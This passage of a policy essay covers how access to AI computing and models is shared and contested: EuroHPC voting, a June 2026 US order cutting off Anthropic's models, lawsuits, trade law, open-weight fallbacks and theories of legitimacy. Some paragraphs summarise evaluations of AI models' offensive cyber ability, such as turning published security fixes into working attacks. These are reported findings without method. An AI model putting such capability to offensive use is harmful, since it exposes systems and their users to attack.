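The 2026 amendment removed the words about civilian applications and added security to the needs that EuroHPC should serve. A month earlier, the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2025) had said that gigafactories should become "key infrastructure" for AI in defence, citing Russia's war against Ukraine. The preamble also points towards stricter limits on foreign-controlled firms in projects with both civilian and military uses. Neither the amendment nor the preamble gives armies priority over scientists, and the board still has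 to write the rules for security projects.

A defence request could put a neutral host in a difficult position. Austria, which is neutral, was chosen by EuroHPC in 2025 to host a computer for AI. Because the machine is publicly owned, Austria could hardly describe its use by a country at war as private trade. Austria's neutrality has an exception for the EU's common foreign policy, but that may not cover a defence request made under EuroHPC's law, which is based on the EU's research powers.

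### When members fall out or go to war

EuroHPC's statutes deal with members that stop paying but contain no clause on war. If a state fails to pay its contribution and ignores a deadline to do so, its "voting rights shall be suspended until the default of its commitments is remedied". The board can also end the membership of "any member that does not fulfil its obligations".

Suppose B, in the earlier example, stops paying for the machine and has its votes suspended. The law requires 75 per cent of "all votes", but it is unclear whether that total includes suspended votes. If it does, A and C have only 70 votes between them and can decide nothing until B pays. If it does not, every decision needs both A and C, so C, which had no influence before, gains a veto.

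A state in EuroHPC that disagrees with the others but pays on time keeps its votes, and it can leave with six months' notice. The Commission can propose removing a member on security grounds only if that member is one of EuroHPC's industry associations, not a state.

Switzerland lost its association with the EU's research programme in a political dispute, after breaking off talks with the EU on a broader treaty in 2021. By then it had helped to pay for LUMI, a EuroHPC computer in Finland. The 2021 law lets former members that contributed to the first machines keep their votes on decisions about those machines, so Switzerland kept its say over LUMI. An agreement signed in November 2025 restored its association.

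For countries outside the EU, association with Horizon Europe is also the closest thing to a rule on access during war. Ukraine and Israel are both associated, so under the wording of the law their researchers could apply for machine time while their countries were at war. In July 2025 the Commission proposed suspending part of Israel's participation because of the war in Gaza, but too few governments supported the proposal. It covered a fund for start-ups, not supercomputers. The decision was the Council's, and EuroHPC's board had no part in it.

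If an EU member state went to war, it would keep its place on the board. The other governments could use Article 7 of the EU treaty to suspend "certain of the rights" of a state that seriously and persistently violates the EU's values, but only after agreeing unanimously that it had done so. They have never reached that agreement about any member.

### The American research resource

The United States allocates research computing without any votes. The National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024, with other federal agencies and about two dozen companies and non-profit organisations. Nvidia offered $30 million worth of computing and software, and Anthropic and OpenAI offered access to their models. Applicants must work at an American institution, and reviewers choose among their projects. A separate part of NAIRR handles sensitive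 data, such as medical records. Bills to give NAIRR a permanent legal basis went before Congress in 2023 and 2025, and in 2025 the foundation invited bids to run a centre that would succeed the pilot. NAIRR's users depend on federal budgets and on what companies choose to give, whereas the law guarantees a EuroHPC host a share of the machine. NAIRR's users have no board where they can object if a donor stops giving, and foreign governments cannot buy a share.

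### Proposals for pooling between states

In late 2026 EuroHPC was the only body through which a large group of states jointly owned computers for AI. Pax Silica, an American-led coalition, coordinates supplies and owns no shared machines. Governments and researchers have proposed several other arrangements.

The most popular model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, although contributions depend on national income and Germany pays about a fifth of the budget. CERN's founding convention bans "work for military requirements" and requires the laboratory to publish its results. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a similar laboratory for trustworthy AI, with tiers of membership so that countries such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada could join. The Commission has compared the gigafactories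 to a "CERN for AI", although companies will own most of their equipment.

The comparison with CERN doesn't hold for publication. Physicists can publish everything they learn about a particle, but an AI laboratory that published the weights of a model able to attack computer systems would lose all control over who used it. If the laboratory kept the weights secret, it would need rules on access, which CERN never needed for its results.

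CERN's convention has no war clause either, though the council can, by a two-thirds majority of all members, expel a member that fails in its obligations. Russia was never a member, but it had a cooperation agreement and its scientists worked on the experiments. After the invasion of Ukraine, the council suspended Russia's observer status and later decided not to renew the agreement, which ran out in November 2024. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutions lost their access. The council only had to let a contract expire, but removing a full member that was still paying its share would have been much harder.

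In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a multinational consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits among themselves. The proposal deliberately left aside how governments might agree to the ban or enforce it. The founders could weight votes by contribution, as Intelsat did. But suspending a member's access would also remove its main reason to obey the ban and give it a motive to build a rival.

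In 2024 the United Nations' advisory body on AI recommended a global fund that would accept money and computing time from governments and companies, under independent management, and help countries that cannot afford their own computing. In February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking donors for the first $3 billion. One of the larger European AI gigafactories could receive at least €2 billion from public funds. A fund that pays for time on other people's machines does not have to choose a host, but it depends on their operators. If a donor cut off a country at war, the fund would have to find the computing elsewhere or drop the country's projects.

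China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with its headquarters probably in Shanghai, and presented it as a way to share AI with developing countries. President Xi Jinping promoted it again at a Pacific Rim summit that November. The proposal had no charter, voting rule, promise of machine time or rules for suspending access. If China supplied the computers, it would be the host state, the producer state and the main donor. Even if other members outvoted it, they would have no way to make it keep the computers running.

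## Ways to contest an access rule

Members of a shared computing body can vote on its rules, but most people and governments that lose access to chips or models had no say in the decision. Contesting an access rule means trying to get it withdrawn, narrowed or suspended, or trying to reduce its effect. The economist Albert Hirschman divided the responses of dissatisfied customers and citizens into "voice" (complaining to whoever is in charge) and "exit" (going elsewhere).

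Voice, or objecting to a rule, needs leverage. A company can sue if a court will hear the case, a government can invoke a treaty that the rule-maker has signed, and a government that controls something the rule-maker needs can threaten to withhold it. Governments can also ask for a change, as allies did around the G7 summit in June 2026, but the rule-maker is free to ignore them. Exit, or going elsewhere, requires another source of compute or models.

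### Suing over the June order

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. It relied on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians who work in Canada. They lost Fable 5 along with everyone else on 12 June. On 23 June Legion sued the US government in a federal court in Washington and asked the court to cancel the order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that Legion also planned to seek a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the government from enforcing the order during the case. Anthropic was not a party.

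Legion argued that the order went beyond both the Export Control Reform Act and the president's emergency economic powers. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion also relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts cancel arbitrary decisions by federal agencies, and said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5.

A plaintiff in an American federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. Legion probably had it, since Anthropic had switched the models off only because of the order. Getting the order reviewed was harder, because Congress has exempted Commerce's work under the Export Control Reform Act from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act. Legion would therefore have had to show that the order fell outside the export control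 law or violated the Constitution. Judges seldom accept the first argument, because it requires showing that the agency plainly exceeded its powers. Legion's version was stronger than most, since BIS had advised for years that using software remotely was not an export.

Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, and a week later *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported that Legion had dropped its claims. No judge had ruled on them. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), and that question is still open. The suit may have put some pressure on Commerce, but the department was already negotiating with Anthropic and eased the restriction on Mythos 5 three days after Legion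 filed, so the talks probably mattered more.

Legion would have struggled to continue its lawsuit, because courts normally dismiss a case once the dispute is over. They make an exception for a wrong that is too brief to litigate and likely to happen to the same plaintiff again. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, had asked who could stop the government from doing the same to another company, such as OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. But an order against OpenAI might not affect Legion.

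A government can also end a much longer case by changing its rules. In 2018 the group Defense Distributed sued over the State Department's export controls on files for 3-D-printed guns. About five years later, the government argued that the claims no longer mattered because the department had stopped regulating the files (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al*, 2023).

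Even an unsuccessful lawsuit can force a government to show its evidence. When Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's blacklisting, the government had to file the record behind its decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called that record "slim". Legion's case ended before Commerce had to file anything, so Commerce's evidence for the June order remains private.

### Why foreign users seldom get that far

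A dentist in Lisbon who lost access to Fable 5 suffered the same kind of injury as Legion, and nationality is not part of the test for standing. But the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. That removes the constitutional argument, one of the two that the Export Control Reform Act leaves open. The other is that Commerce plainly exceeded its powers. Judges seldom accept that argument, and few foreign users would pay American lawyers to make it.

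Portuguese courts would not help much either. States are generally immune from lawsuits in each other's courts over their official acts, so the dentist could not sue the US government there. He could sue Anthropic, but contracts usually excuse a provider that stops service to obey the law. A Dutch court did order a delivery for the Soviet pipeline in 1982, but the defendant was an American company's Dutch subsidiary, which had goods to deliver.

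Foreign users therefore depend on Americans who suffer the same loss and sue. In June there were many such Americans. If Anthropic uses its new right to collect citizenship data, a future order could leave most Americans unaffected, and far fewer people would then have both a complaint and a court willing to hear it.

### Trade law and the security exception

Only governments can bring cases at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Their main complaint about chip controls would be that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's treaty on goods, forbids members to restrict exports through bans or licences. The treaty has some exceptions, and the important one is article XXI, which lets a member take any action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain situations, including trade in goods that supply a military establishment, and war or another "emergency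 in international relations". For decades governments disagreed about whether anyone other than the member invoking this article could review its claim.

*Russia – Traffic in Transit* was the first case to decide the point. In 2016 Russia stopped Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory on the usual routes to Kazakhstan and other markets. Ukraine complained, and Russia replied that the WTO's judges had no power to review a security measure. The United States, although not a party, supported Russia on this point. The panel rejected the argument in April 2019. It held that a state may decide for itself what its essential security interests are, but that a panel must check three things:

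- An emergency must really exist. Armed conflict or a grave crisis qualifies, but an ordinary political or economic quarrel does not.
- The state must name its security interests in good faith, and not use them to disguise a trade dispute.
- The measure must be at least a plausible way of protecting those interests.

Russia passed all three tests because its relations with Ukraine had been in crisis since 2014, so Ukraine lost the case. In December 2022, panels applied the same reasoning to reject the United States' security defence for its 2018 steel and aluminium tariffs and for a rule that goods from Hong Kong be labelled as coming from China. In both cases the panels found no sufficiently grave emergency.

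In December 2022, China complained to the WTO about the American chip controls introduced that October. The United States agreed to talk but replied that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security. Two years later, China still had not asked for a panel. It may have doubted that it would win, since the United States could rely on the exception for goods that supply a military, which applies even without an emergency. That argument would be plausible for a processor that could train military models, but much weaker for a chip bound for a Brazilian bank.

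China also had little to gain from winning. A losing party may appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. An appeal therefore stops a ruling from taking effect, as happened when the United States appealed the steel and Hong Kong rulings. The EU, China and other members have set up a substitute appeal process, but the United States has not joined it. Even a final ruling would only require a state to change its rule and let the winner impose trade penalties if it did not, so companies would get no compensation for the chips they could not buy.

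The June order would be an even harder case, because a user of Fable 5 buys a service. The WTO's treaty on services mainly protects foreign sellers against the countries they sell to, and it has few rules on countries that stop their own companies from selling abroad. A government whose hospitals lost the service would struggle to identify an obligation that Washington had broken.

Older treaties between two countries sometimes offer a better forum while they remain in force. In October 2018 the International Court of Justice, acting under a 1955 friendship treaty, ordered the United States to let food, medicine and aircraft safety parts reach Iran despite US sanctions. The United States announced the same day that it would end the treaty.

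### Laws that forbid compliance

A government can also forbid companies on its territory to obey a foreign rule. The EU adopted its blocking statute in 1996 against American laws that penalised foreign companies for doing business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute bars European companies from complying with the laws it lists without the European Commission's permission, and lets them recover losses those laws cause. It worked best at the start, when the EU combined it with a WTO complaint and the two sides settled. The United States agreed to spare European companies the harshest measures, and for more than twenty years American presidents suspended the part of the Cuba law that let Americans sue these companies.

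In 2018 the EU added the restored American sanctions on Iran to the list, with much less success. Large European companies left Iran anyway because the American market was worth more to them than the Iranian one, and SWIFT suspended service to some Iranian banks. Britain, France and Germany set up a company called INSTEX to handle trade with Iran without using dollars. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023.

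In November 2018 the German operator Telekom Deutschland ended its phone and internet contract with Bank Melli Iran, which was under American sanctions. Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. The bank sued, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban on complying with such sanctions applies even if no American official has given an order. If the evidence suggests that a company was obeying the sanctions, the company must prove that it had another reason. But the court also told judges to weigh the company's likely losses before cancelling its decision, which gives a company with large American sales a good argument for letting the decision stand.

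The statute could not have helped European users in June 2026. American export controls are not on its list, and adding them would have changed little because the order addressed a company in California and required nothing of the Europeans who lost the service. A blocking law can only affect a rule that someone within reach of its courts has to carry out, such as a US rule requiring a European cloud company to refuse a customer.

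China's version is newer and stronger. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 allows Chinese citizens and companies to sue anyone who carries out discriminatory foreign measures against them. In April 2026 the government added a decree on foreign jurisdiction that, according to CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), provides for countermeasures, claims for damages and a "Malicious Entity List". Chinese officials decide which foreign measures are improper, using a definition that covers acts that violate international law and harm China's interests or its citizens' rights, according to Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026).

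The first orders followed within weeks. On 2 May China's commerce ministry forbade anyone in China, including foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries, to comply with American sanctions on five refineries that had traded with Iran. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) reports that the justice ministry first used the April decree on 15 May, against an EU investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. Neither order concerned chips or models. A foreign bank in Shanghai that is asked to deal with the refineries must now break either the American rule or the Chinese one. The commerce ministry's order gives the bank a reason to disobey Washington but does not remove the risk of American penalties.

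Another Chinese regulation of April 2026 could matter more for computing. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* explains that it limits gathering information about Chinese supply chains. American chip rules depend on such information because exporters must find out who owns a buyer and who will use the chips. If Chinese companies cannot lawfully answer these questions, American licences become harder to get, which could hurt the Chinese buyers the regulation is meant to protect.

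### Withholding something in return

China's strongest reply to American chip controls has been to restrict exports of minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which many observers saw as retaliation for tighter chip rules, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earth elements, some of which go into the strong magnets used in missiles and electric cars.

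China's export controls of 9 October 2025 copied the American method. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that they covered, for the first time, goods made outside China with Chinese rare earths. A foreign manufacturer would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain magnets and other parts if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. Officials would have reviewed case by case any application involving the most advanced chips or AI with potential military uses. China could threaten these controls because it refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths.

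BIS had extended its blacklists to the subsidiaries of listed companies ten days earlier. Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, and in November each side suspended its new rule for a year. The threat had won a concession in about a month, which three years of complaint at the WTO had not done. But the older American chip controls and China's licences for the first seven elements stayed in place. China's suspension of the October rules now lasts only until 10 January 2027. The American rule on remote access also took effect during the truce.

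International law lets states retaliate in two ways. An unfriendly act that breaks no obligation, such as ending an aid programme, needs no justification. A countermeasure does, because it would otherwise be unlawful. The UN's International Law Commission set out the usual conditions in 2001:

- The target state must have broken an obligation that it owes to the state taking the countermeasure.
- Except in urgent cases, the injured state must first ask it to stop, give notice and offer to negotiate.
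- The measure must be proportionate, reversible as far as possible, and directed at getting the other state to comply.
- It may not involve force or violate basic human rights, and it must end when the other state complies.

A 1978 air-travel dispute shows what "proportionate" means in practice. France stopped an American airline from changing to a smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris, although the airline believed a treaty allowed the change. In response, the United States prepared to bar some of Air France's flights to Los Angeles. Arbitrators found this proportionate even though the airlines' losses were unequal, because the principle at stake affected many other routes.

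China would find it hard to defend the October controls as countermeasures. It says that American chip controls break trade law, but WTO rules forbid members to retaliate for such breaches without the organisation's permission. The October controls also covered manufacturers everywhere, while a countermeasure may target only the state that broke the law. China presented its controls as protecting national security, a justification it rejects when the United States uses it.

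The states with the better legal case have less to withhold in retaliation. Malaysia could argue that the November 2026 rule wrongly regulates Malaysian companies on Malaysian soil, but retaliating against a country that supplies its processors would be risky. Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent states to use whatever strengths they have, such as the Netherlands' control of the best chipmaking machines, to bargain for continuity guarantees before a crisis. Small states could also combine their threats, as the northern neutrals did in 1780, although few sell anything that the United States cannot do without.

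### What a state can replace

Users who have prepared to exit a shared system need nobody's permission when they leave. Woodward and Rogoyski say most states can afford to run a capable model but not to train one that matches the leaders. They cite projections that a single training run for a leading model will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Britain's best public AI computer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts.

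A state can match last year's models more easily than the newest ones. Better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, so a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 might cost a few million to train in 2026. Adapting an existing open-weight model to a national language also costs a few million, and a public team to test models costs tens of millions a year. Woodward and Rogoyski think these cheaper models are good enough for much defensive security work, including sorting logs and deciding which software to repair first. They recommend that organisations use two suppliers, preferably under different governments, keep one open-weight model as a fallback, and regularly test switching between them.

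How good the fallback is depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the overall lag at four months in May 2026. A September report by Mozilla found 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that models can complete. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises a third method, used by the engineer Sebastian Raschka. His method put the lag at 93 days on 3 December, counting from when Claude Fable 5.1 reached the score of the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag was 64 days when Kimi came out, and it grows daily until a better open model appears.

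The lag is longer in cybersecurity, the ability that prompted the June order. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. In October, Epoch AI estimated six to seven months. Even a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in what models can do. When British and American government testers tried Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in a browser component, it never ran its own code on the target, which is the most serious kind of attack. The best closed models succeeded about 20 times on average. These comparisons use released models, and trusted partners may have better ones.

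Most users also cannot run the best open models themselves. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported that Mozilla's recommended setup for Kimi K3 has at least 64 AI processors. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. A small hospital that counts on a four-month lag may therefore find that the models it can run are much further behind.

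### How governments can close the exit

A fallback at home depends on chips that the US government can keep off the market. Most users of the largest open models would rent machines instead, as the Little Tech Association, a group of American start-ups, pointed out in a July 2026 letter to the government. The association argued that cloud companies are well placed to check users and limit misuse. The same position also lets these companies cut users off.

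The letter responded to reports that the administration was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. The association, writing for 179 founders and companies, wanted safeguards based on a model's abilities and users, not on whether its weights were public. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint statement arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. Both companies sell closed models that compete with the free ones, but open models also pose a real risk. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

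An American ban would apply to American cloud companies wherever they operate, so a dependent state that runs a Chinese model on rented American servers could lose both the model and the servers at once. Weights already stored on the state's own machines would keep working.

The maker of an open-weight model can still withhold the next version. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The Chinese government could also order its companies to stop publishing weights, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese targets. Dependent states that treat Chinese models as insurance against US restrictions therefore rely on the Chinese government to keep allowing their release.

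Some critics think this worry is excessive because controls on copyable software fail. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s but had largely given up by 2000 because the knowledge had spread anyway. Woodward and Rogoyski accept the comparison but reply that such controls fail slowly, and that a state can suffer harm in the meantime. Their argument is stronger for cyber defence than for most uses. A school loses little by running a model six months out of date, but a power company that does so might face attackers who have the newer one.

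### How long each route takes

| Dispute | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order to Anthropic | Hours | Models unavailable worldwide |
| Legion's lawsuit | About two weeks | Dropped without a ruling |
| Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon in California | 17 days to an injunction; under six months to a judgment | Mostly won; a court in Washington upheld a separate measure |
| China's October 2025 rare-earth controls | About a month | Each side suspended its newest rule |
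| Bank Melli Iran against Telekom Deutschland | Three years to a ruling from the EU's highest court | Companies may have to prove their reasons |
| Ukraine's WTO complaint against Russia | Two and a half years | Ukraine lost |
| China's WTO complaint over US steel tariffs | More than four and a half years | China won, but the US appeal blocked the ruling |

Slow ways to contest a rule make some sense when the rule lasts. The American chip controls on China, for example, have been in force since October 2022, long enough for a trade case to finish. But slow routes make little sense for a model that a provider can switch off overnight and restore within three weeks.

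A quick injunction might not have helped much in June either. If a customer had sued over the export order on 13 June and won as quickly as Anthropic did against the Pentagon, the injunction would have come on 30 June, the day Commerce withdrew the order. Until then, a hospital that used Fable 5 would have needed a model from another provider or one running on its own machines.

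## When an access rule is legitimate

A hospital that keeps a second model ready can work around an access rule without deciding whether the rule is legitimate, meaning that it deserves obedience. Courts do not decide that either, because they rule only on whether an order is lawful. The distinction matters in practice because a foreign user who thinks an order is legitimate has a reason to stay off the model until the order ends, while one who thinks it is not may see nothing wrong with hiding their location to regain access.

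*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of "legitimate". An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it has that right. A survey could establish sociological legitimacy, but most disputes are about normative legitimacy.

Legitimacy is a lower standard than justice. People who disagree about who most deserves a scarce chip may still agree to respect one body's decisions. Buchanan and Keohane argue that institutions could achieve little if everyone withheld support until those institutions were fully just. People have a reason to follow a legitimate institution's rules without first approving each one, much as a club member follows a rule he finds silly because he agreed to the rules when he joined.

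### Consent, service, performance and procedure

The oldest account of legitimacy rests on the consent of states. On this view, a state must follow a rule because it agreed to do so, and an international body is legitimate if states set it up through the proper legal steps. The judges in the *Wimbledon* case reasoned this way when they held Germany to its treaty obligations on the Kiel Canal.

Buchanan and Keohane raise several objections to the view that state consent is enough to make an institution legitimate. A dictatorship has no right to speak for its people, so it cannot pass one on. Weak states often agree only because staying out would leave them much worse off, as when the Emirates accepted American conditions for chips it could not get elsewhere. Even a democracy's consent means little once officials are making detailed decisions that voters never considered. Buchanan and Keohane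 still treat an institution as probably illegitimate if democratic states do not continue to consent to it, and they suggest that governments might periodically reaffirm its treaty.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz started from the person who receives the command. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer is that an authority is legitimate when it serves the people under it. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out Raz's three conditions:

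- People do better, by the reasons they already have, if they follow the authority than if they judge for themselves.
- The matter is one in which acting well is more important than deciding for oneself.
- The authority bases its commands on the reasons that already apply to those people.

Suppose a competent agency tells a hospital's technicians to switch off a program because of a flaw they cannot assess. The technicians want to protect patients' records, and they will protect them better by obeying. Their consent matters little, since Raz thought consent could be decisive only in marginal cases.

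Raz also wrote that "to exist authorities must be knowable" to those they govern, which is a problem for anyone who rules by secret letter. But Kirby shows that other parts of Raz's work conflict with this, and that Raz has to choose between them. If people need good grounds for trusting an authority, a secret regulator has no authority over them, however competent it is, but it might if they don't need such grounds.

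Raz's account makes it unusually easy for foreign rule-makers to have authority. Raz acknowledges that some of his critics think political authority needs a special bond between rulers and ruled. The American Commerce Department has no such bond with a Portuguese hospital, but on Raz's view it could have authority over the hospital if its instructions were good enough. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test fails to explain when a democratic government is legitimate. Voters often accept a decision because of how they reached it, even when an expert would have chosen better.

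Buchanan and Keohane look at how an institution performs. It must not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights such as physical security and subsistence. It must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide significantly better. It must also live up to its own procedures and goals, which they call institutional integrity. They criticise the International Monetary Fund, for example, because research found that in the 1990s it enforced its lending conditions less strictly on countries with rich and powerful patrons. Commerce faces a similar question because it imposed controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 but not on comparable ones.

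Outsiders usually cannot check these conditions themselves, so Buchanan and Keohane also require openness. An institution must publicly justify its important decisions, release the information critics need, and be able to change its own standards of accountability in response to criticism. They compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who will not let a mechanic examine the car, because the refusal itself gives the buyer reason to suspect a fault.

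They wrote this standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, so applying it to a single ministry or company is an extension. Keohane set some precedent for this when he later adapted it to places where the state is weak.

Global administrative law focuses on procedure. *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart, 2005) observes that officials and committees increasingly make rules for people who cannot hold them to account. It proposes applying the ordinary duties of a government agency beyond the state, so affected people should get notice and a chance to comment, the decision-maker should give reasons, and someone else should be able to review the decision. Esty (2006) adds more detailed tools, including published drafts, a clearly identified decision-maker and documented decisions.

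*Global Governance as Administration* (Kingsbury et al., 2005) counts both national regulators whose decisions affect foreigners and private bodies as part of global administration. One of its examples is the Forest Stewardship Council, a private organisation that certifies timber from well-managed forests and faces the same demands for consultation and review. AI companies that write rules for armies and ministries are at least as important to the public. However, good procedure does not guarantee a good rule. An agency could consult everyone, publish its reasons, hear appeals and still refuse access to every hospital in a poor country.

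### The producer's responsibility

Companies and producer states often defend their restrictions by pointing out that they made the technology. The argument has four steps:

1. People who make something may normally decide whom to share it with.
2. Someone who supplies a dangerous tool shares the blame for harm that he could have foreseen.
3. It is unfair to blame people for harm that they had no power to prevent.
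4. A producer may therefore restrict access in order to prevent harm for which it would share the blame.

Fried similarly describes Anthropic as arguing, in its dispute with the Pentagon, that developers cannot disclaim responsibility for what customers do with their systems. A state can also argue that it is responsible for a dangerous export it allowed, even though a private company made the product. Both arguments support limits on harmful uses better than limits on who may use a system, since nobody would have blamed Anthropic or Washington if a dentist in Lisbon had used Fable 5 to write to patients.

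One serious objection is that restricting access may only move the danger elsewhere. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that people who lose a supervised service may move to channels that nobody can monitor. It cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. The survey concerned workplace bans, so it is weak evidence of how armies or ministries react to export controls.

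The producer can reply that it is responsible for its own conduct, just as a pharmacist may refuse to sell poison to a suspicious customer even if the shop next door will. That is a fair answer for a company that refuses to take part in something, but a poor one for a government that justifies a rule as a way to prevent attacks, because the attackers may be able to use another model instead. Anthropic's tests of rival models suggested that attackers could have done so in June.

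A company that has encouraged hospitals to depend on its model may share the blame if patients suffer when it suddenly withdraws the model. The responsibility that lets a producer restrict access therefore also gives it a reason to warn users first, whenever the danger allows.

### A say for everyone affected

*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces a different idea to the Roman law code of the emperor Justinian, that what touches everyone similarly needs everyone's approval. The political philosopher Robert Goodin gave the principle its best-known modern defence in 2007. The argument is that democracy is valuable because people should share control over decisions that shape their lives. National borders are a poor guide to who those people are, so anyone a decision affects should have some influence over it, whatever their nationality. The order of June 2026 switched off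 a service for customers worldwide, and the foreign customers had no vote in the country that issued the order.

Goodin noticed that nobody can tell whom a decision will affect until it is made, and that the result depends on who takes part. He concluded that everyone whom any possible outcome might affect should be included. A footnote in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (Benvenisti, 2013) quotes his definition of the affected, which covers "anything that might possibly happen as a result of the decision". Under that definition, almost everybody should vote on almost everything.

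*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's broad reading is the only coherent one, but argues that it defeats the principle's original purpose of working out who should take part in which decision. The paper adds that if people take part because their interests are at stake, it is not obvious that they should have equal votes. For access rules, votes weighted by stake could be worse than equal votes. American chip controls affect Chinese companies more than anyone else, so weighting votes by impact would give the targets of the controls the greatest say over them.

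The principle is easier to defend if people can have influence without a vote. Fung and Gray mention weaker forms, such as a right to speak at a hearing or a duty on officials to consider how their decisions affect outsiders. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* treats the principle as a claim about who is entitled to be included, and leaves open how to include them. A right to speak can also be limited to people whose important and legitimate interests are at risk. Patients who depend on a hospital's software would qualify. An army that wants a model for choosing targets is affected too, but few people would think this entitles it to help write the rule.

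A narrower principle would include only people whom a law commands. It would have given a voice to Anthropic, which had to obey the June order, but not to the dentist, whose case illustrates why the principle is not enough on its own. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that even the best version of this principle has serious difficulties and that the all-affected principle must supplement it.

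### Freedom from another's unchecked will

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit would have found something wrong before 12 June. He argues that people are unfree whenever somebody else can interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never does. His standard example is a slave whose kind master may leave him alone for years. The slave still lives as he likes only because the master permits it, so he has good reason to keep the master happy. Pettit calls this power domination and defines freedom as its absence.

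A dependent state is in a similar position if one foreign government can switch off the models in its hospitals without having to give reasons or answer to anyone. Its ministers may avoid criticising that government long before it threatens them. Pettit would conclude that the state has reason to reject the arrangement until something checks that power, even if the foreign government uses it gently. Gray, whose contribution Fung and Gray summarise, is likewise mainly concerned with the unequal relationship that makes a harmful decision possible.

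Critics reply that power is everywhere and that what matters is how likely people are to use it. A country's neighbours could always combine to invade it, and it would be strange to call every small country unfree for that reason. A supplier also has little hold over customers who can easily switch.

The point about switching is a good one, and it limits the argument to cases where leaving is slow or difficult. The point about likelihood has been weaker since June, when a remote possibility became an order in one afternoon. Defenders of Pettit's view can also concede that nobody can abolish every power to harm, and still ask for checks on the powers that matter most, through published limits, independent review, or an alternative supply that makes the threat less useful. A dependent state can create only the last of these without the rule-maker's agreement.

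### Acting first in an emergency

Officials who cut off access without notice usually rely on urgency. Their argument needs all of the following to be true:

1. Continued access threatens serious harm.
2. The harm could happen before a normal procedure is complete.
3. Cutting off access would prevent much of it.
4. The cut-off would do less harm than it prevents.

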